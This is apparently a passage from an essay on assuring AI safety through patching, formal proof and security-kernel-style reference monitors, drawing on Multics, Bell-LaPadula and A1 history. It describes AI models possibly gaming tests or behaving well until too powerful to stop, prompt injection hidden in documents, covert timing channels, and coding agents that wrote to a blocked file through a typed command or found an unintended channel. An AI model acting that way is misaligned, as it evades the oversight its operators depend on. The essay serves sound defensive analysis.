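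Another argument for patching is that it worked for aviation, a claim that led to a public dispute in 2026. Engineers have no grand theory of why aircraft crash. They inspected engines for metal fatigue, then moved on to other problems, while testing, building in redundancy and watching for early signs of trouble. On this view, AI developers should also fix problems as they arise, because research won't find anything deep without real systems to study. Opponents reply that AI models, unlike aircraft, might cheat on their tests. A patched model could be like a prisoner who stops trying to escape after being punished for every attempt. The guards can't tell whether he has given up or is waiting until he is stronger than they are.

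Aviation's record partly supports patching. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run. Under plausible assumptions, this holds even if the aircraft keep flying after a fault is found and some repairs are imperfect. This result counts against any general claim that patching is futile.

But aviation has never relied on patching alone. Manufacturers have to show good reason to trust an aircraft's design before it carries passengers, and the rules require that no single fault can cause a catastrophe. Many faults therefore show up first in incidents that people survive. Investigators study those incidents, and regulators can ground a fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Even after a fatal crash, regulators and engineers are still there to learn from it. Patching would work as well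 in AI only if dangerous faults showed up first in failures that people notice and can recover from. The Hugging Face break-in was a failure of that kind, but a model that behaved well until it was too powerful to stop would give no such warning.

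## Can design and proof do better, in operating systems and in AI?

Instead of testing every program, Schell proposed making most programs irrelevant to security by using a security kernel. The kernel is a set of perhaps ten to twenty small subroutines with sole control of the hardware that stores information. Every other program must call one of them to read or write anything. In the 1979 article, Schell compares the kernel to a cipher machine, which lets people send secrets over an ordinary telephone line because secrecy no longer depends on the line.

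### One check in place of endless attacks

The design starts with a mathematical model that states exactly who may have access to what. The Air Force's model came mainly from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula at the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) describe its two main rules in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, a history of the field. The first is that users can't read anything above their clearance, as with paper documents. The second is that a program that is reading secret information can't write to a file with a lower classification. The military had no such rule for paper, because it trusted people with clearances not to copy secrets into open files. But a program might be a Trojan horse, which does a useful job while secretly doing harm.

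Bell and LaPadula then proved by induction that if the computer starts in a secure state, and every operation the kernel permits leads from one secure state to another, no series of operations can reach an insecure state. Suppose a kernel has 20 subroutines and an attack is a series of 100 calls to them. There are 20<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>130</sup>, possible attacks, even ignoring the different inputs each call can take. Under the theorem, 20 proofs, one for each subroutine, cover them all. Programs outside the kernel can therefore be hostile without making the system insecure, and the evaluator only has to verify that the real kernel matches the model. Schell claimed that this protects even against "clever attacks that the kernel designers never contemplated".

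The argument holds only if the kernel meets the three requirements for a reference monitor. It must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. Schell calls these requirements completeness, isolation and verifiability.

MITRE built the 1,000-instruction prototype that a tiger team failed to break into. It ran in 1974 on a commercial minicomputer, the PDP-11/45, and had about 20 subroutines. The design had a mathematical proof, but Schell says that the check of the code relied more on careful engineering and extensive testing. This was a limited concession to testing, because the testers had a tiny program and a precise statement of what each part should do, much like the engineer with Dijkstra's adder. But the testing did not prove that the running system matched the design.

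The prototype wasn't meant to be fast, so the Air Force used Multics to measure how much the checks would slow a system down. With all the checks that a kernel would make, Multics ran less than 1% slower. This version scattered the checks through the operating system, so the result showed that they took little time but not that anyone could verify them on a system that size.

### Real kernels

Practical systems needed exceptions to the model. A program that manages a shared printer has to handle both top-secret and unclassified files, but the rule against writing to a lower classification forbids this. MacKenzie and Pottinger explain that designers exempted such programs from the rule and then had to verify both those programs and the kernel.

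A program can also leak a secret without writing anything. Suppose the computer stops other users from changing an unclassified file while the program has it open. An accomplice who keeps trying to change the file can tell whether it is open, so the program can send the secret one bit at a time by opening and closing the file. The two rules don't prevent this. Engineers call such a path a covert channel, and they found that they could slow these channels down but not eliminate them all.

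Kernels also grew. Honeywell's SCOMP had about 10,000 lines of code in its kernel and another 10,000 in trusted programs outside it. A kernel that the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) wrote for its VAX computers had almost 50,000 statements. In the early 1980s, a specialist could verify two to six lines of code per working day. At that rate, one person would have needed 33 to 100 years to verify the VAX kernel, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists then.

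The Orange Book's highest class, A1, required makers to prove that a system's design specification matched its security model, but not that the program matched the specification. Officials expected to add a class for proofs of code but never did. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built a leading theorem-proving program, called proving only the design a "travesty of mathematical proof", because programmers might not have followed the verified design. Peter Neumann, who worked on a verified operating system at the research institute SRI, thought that proofs of code were useless if the specification was wrong. He also pointed out that by the time anyone had proved a whole system correct, its maker would be three or four releases ahead.

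Few customers wanted A1 systems. SCOMP earned the first A1 rating in 1985 and sold fewer than 30 copies. Honeywell's marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over the class below, so the company dropped formal proof from the next version. DEC field-tested the VAX kernel and expected it to earn an A1 rating, then cancelled it for lack of buyers. Schell's GEMSOS also earned an A1 rating. It was one of the few systems to use the security features Intel had built into its processors, but Schell admitted to Muehlhauser that GEMSOS was hardly a major market win for Intel.

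Schell blames government policy as well as the commercial interests he described to Muehlhauser. Export controls made A1 systems hard to sell even to allies. He also thinks the NSA drove off commercial suppliers by promising high-assurance products of its own, none of which reached A1. He complains that the government spends billions looking for attacks on weak systems and very little on building strong ones.

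MacKenzie and Pottinger agree about export controls, but their explanation is mostly about slow development and weak demand. A1 systems took so long to build and evaluate that they were out of date when they went on sale. Evaluating Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a military network, took five years. DEC conceived the VAX kernel in 1981 and began full field tests in late 1989, when much of the market had moved from shared computers to workstations. Buyers chose cheaper and newer products, and low sales kept the price of secure ones high. Banks cared more about unauthorised changes to their data than about secrecy, and had no use for the military's levels of classification. These problems could account for most of the failure even if nobody had wanted computers to stay insecure.

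Weak demand for the kernels left little evidence of how they held up in use, though it doesn't show that they were insecure. At a conference in 2013, Schell said that 1980s techniques had produced "bug-free software", and gave Multics and Blacker as examples. Former NSA employees in the audience supported him, saying that the agency had run a Multics system for years without patching it. But by Schell's own argument about Enigma, years without patching are little proof that a system is secure.

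Rick Smith's rebuttal on Cryptosmith argues that "bug-free" software is actually software too hard to patch, so its owners protect it by restricting everything around it. As evidence, Smith cites two Multics systems he had worked with. Honeywell occasionally updated one, and the NSA added security features to the other before using it, but neither fact shows that Multics had a security flaw. Smith also heard second-hand that Blacker had passed its A1 evaluation but was not safe to deploy. If true, this would be more damaging, because it would mean that a system could meet the highest standard and still be unfit for use.

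### What a proof leaves out

Schell's 2001 essay listed six hard problems that kernels had not solved, and he told Muehlhauser in 2014 that the list was still reasonable. Two were finding trap doors in hardware and in programmers' tools. Two involved covert channels, those that signal through timing and those in systems with end-to-end encryption. Another was proving that source code matches its specification and that the finished program matches the source code. The last was denial of service, in which an attacker stops a system from working.

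Bell and LaPadula's model may also define security incorrectly. In 1985, John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary computer called System Z, which responds to any request by lowering every user and every file to the lowest classification. Every user can then read every file, yet McLean claimed that Bell and LaPadula's theorem still holds for System Z. Specialists disagree about whether this refutes the model.

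Muehlhauser had made the general point a year before he interviewed Schell, in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). In one of his examples, Michael Rabin published an encryption system in 1979 with a proof that breaking it was as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a chosen message. The proof was correct, but Rabin hadn't allowed for that kind of attack. In another case, a "provably secure" digital signature scheme turned out to be easy to break because of an error in its four-page proof. Muehlhauser still wanted proofs for advanced AI, because they give more confidence than people could have without them.

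### Provably safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only path to AI that people can be sure of controlling. They start from the premises that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and that checking a proof takes little computation even when finding it is very hard. In their proposal, people would write the safety requirements with help from AI, and an AI would write a program together with a proof that the program meets them. Secure hardware would check the proof and refuse to run any program without a valid one. They expect most of these programs to be ordinary code, because neural networks look too messy to verify. AI would extract what a neural network had learned and rewrite it in this form.

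Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal has the same structure as Schell's kernel. Safety depends on a small checker and on the requirements, so the AI that writes the programs can be brilliant or hostile without making the system unsafe. But the military already had written rules for who could read what, and Bell and LaPadula only had to turn them into mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro want guarantees about things that are much less clearly defined, such as a DNA synthesis machine that won't operate without a proof of safety.

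Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can specify harm in the physical world precisely enough. To prove that a new virus was harmless, he argues, a computer would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Dickson also discusses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in a Mars mission. Even a perfect proof about a DNA machine wouldn't show that a physical machine matched the one described in the proof. This resembles Schell's problem of trap doors in hardware.

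A reply to Dickson's post says he attacks an exaggerated version of the idea. Supporters of proof have also proposed narrower guarantees, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a guarantee is much easier to specify and could be well worth having. But a list of known pathogens wouldn't cover one an AI had just invented, which is among the dangers people most want to rule out.

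Even a simple specification can fail if the hardware doesn't behave as the proof assumes. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares give an example on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* An engineer might prove from a computer's circuit diagram that a program can't change a certain memory cell. The program could still change it with a "rowhammer" attack, which rapidly changes the cells on either side and so disturbs the protected cell electrically. A security kernel with a flawless proof could lose its isolation this way. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are about as worried about AI as anyone, say they aren't asking for a proof of safety and that one is probably impossible even in principle.

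Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI safety researcher, likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this is no substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks anyone who built verified tools instead of generally capable AI would lose out to competitors. The A1 systems lost their market in a similar way.

### What cheap proofs change

The effort needed for proof has fallen sharply since Schell's time, especially in the past year or so. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives figures for seL4, a modern kernel with a proof that its code matches its specification. A1 never required such a proof. The kernel has 8,700 lines of code, and the proof has about 165,000, or 19 for each line of code. When the developers added one feature, they needed about a person-year to verify the kernel again.

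Donaldson, who spent years on formal verification before mostly switching to random testing, thinks AI may finally make formal verification practical. He saw a sudden, large improvement in AI's ability to write proofs in late 2025. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a conventional program can check each proof. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, DEC's VAX kernel would have needed about 950,000 lines of proof. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) mentions a 986,000-line formal work on economics written by AI. The comparison is rough, because some lines are much harder than others, but a proof of that length may now be feasible.

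AI agents, AI models that carry out tasks using software tools, can still get stuck on large projects. *Vero* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, since overtaken by newer models, met 87.3% of the individual specifications when it wrote both the code and the proofs, but finished whole projects less reliably. The agents settled on a program early, and when a proof stalled, they kept working on it instead of going back to simplify the program. Schell's approach was to keep the program simple enough to verify from the start.

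Making proofs easier to produce could remove much of what made A1 systems slow and expensive. If AI can redo a proof whenever the code changes, Neumann's problem of proving an obsolete version largely goes away. But *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* warns that easier proofs don't by themselves make the result easier to trust, because somebody still has to decide whether the theorem is the right one.

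*SWE-Proof* (2026) measured how much this matters by having AI agents fix real software problems. Agents that wrote their own specifications and proved their code against them did no better than agents that used no proofs. When agents were given a correct specification, the success rate rose from 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the proof system. Part of that gain came from the specification revealing which parts of the program needed attention, but about seven percentage points remained after allowing for this. People broadly agree on what software should do in ordinary programming problems like these, but agreeing on what counts as safe behaviour by an AI would be much harder.

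### A reference monitor for AI agents

The closest current successor to Schell's design is a proposal to put a reference monitor around an AI agent. The agent might send email, edit files or run commands, and any text it reads may contain hidden instructions from an attacker. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, point out that developers often try to control agents with written rules, such as an instruction to stay in one folder. They find that such rules meet none of the requirements that James Anderson's panel set in 1972. The model may not follow the rules, hostile text can override them, and nobody can verify how a neural network will respond to them.

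So the check has to sit outside the model. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mandatory kernel between the agent and everything it reads, remembers or does. For *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that tracks which earlier events could have influenced each action. In their example, an agent reads a supplier's document containing a hidden instruction to send out private data. It then opens a confidential file and tries to email someone outside the company. Even if the attacker has fooled the model completely, the monitor blocks the email under a rule against any outgoing message that both carries sensitive data and depends on an untrusted source. The rule serves a similar purpose to Bell and LaPadula's ban on writing secrets to a less secret file.

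*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a proof about one such monitor, which permanently withdraws every tool a hidden instruction could use as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. The proof shows that hidden instructions then can't leak anything that the agent's normal task wouldn't also have revealed. It covers a wide range of model behaviour, but it assumes that each hidden instruction triggers a single action and that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys. The monitor can also make the agent less useful, since an agent that loses its email tool after reading a message can't reply to it.

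Covert timing channels, one of Schell's hard problems, also arise in Dongol's work. Suppose a user approves the exact wording of a reply, and a hidden instruction tells the agent to send some private data instead. The monitor allows this only if the data is identical to the approved reply. The attacker receives the same message either way, but it arrives one step earlier if the two match. An attacker who can time the message can therefore tell whether the private data matches the reply.

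Existing products don't yet meet Schell's requirement of completeness. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that when the file-editing tool blocked a write to a file, the agent could still write to it with a typed command. OpenAI's agents likewise found a way to communicate that the company hadn't intended, and a monitor could have stopped them only if it covered that channel.

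A monitor that did cover every route could guarantee that an agent never takes certain actions, regardless of the model's goals or beliefs, but its owners would still have to decide which actions to forbid. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) notes that the reference monitor concept doesn't specify which policy to enforce, and Palumbo and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. *Kairos* (2026) adds that whether an action is legitimate often depends on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block an action will therefore refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

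Suppose a company lets an agent pay approved suppliers up to $10,000 at a time. A monitor can prevent larger payments and payments to anyone else. It can't ensure that the company needed what it bought, or that the agent's report to its manager is honest. *Kairos* explicitly leaves out harm done by what an agent tells its user. Schell's kernel had the same limitation, since it could stop a targeting program from leaking secrets but not from choosing the wrong target. The Air Force could accept that because it wanted the kernel only to protect information, and still had officers to judge the program's advice. A company that leaves such judgements to an AI agent needs some reason besides the monitor to trust them.
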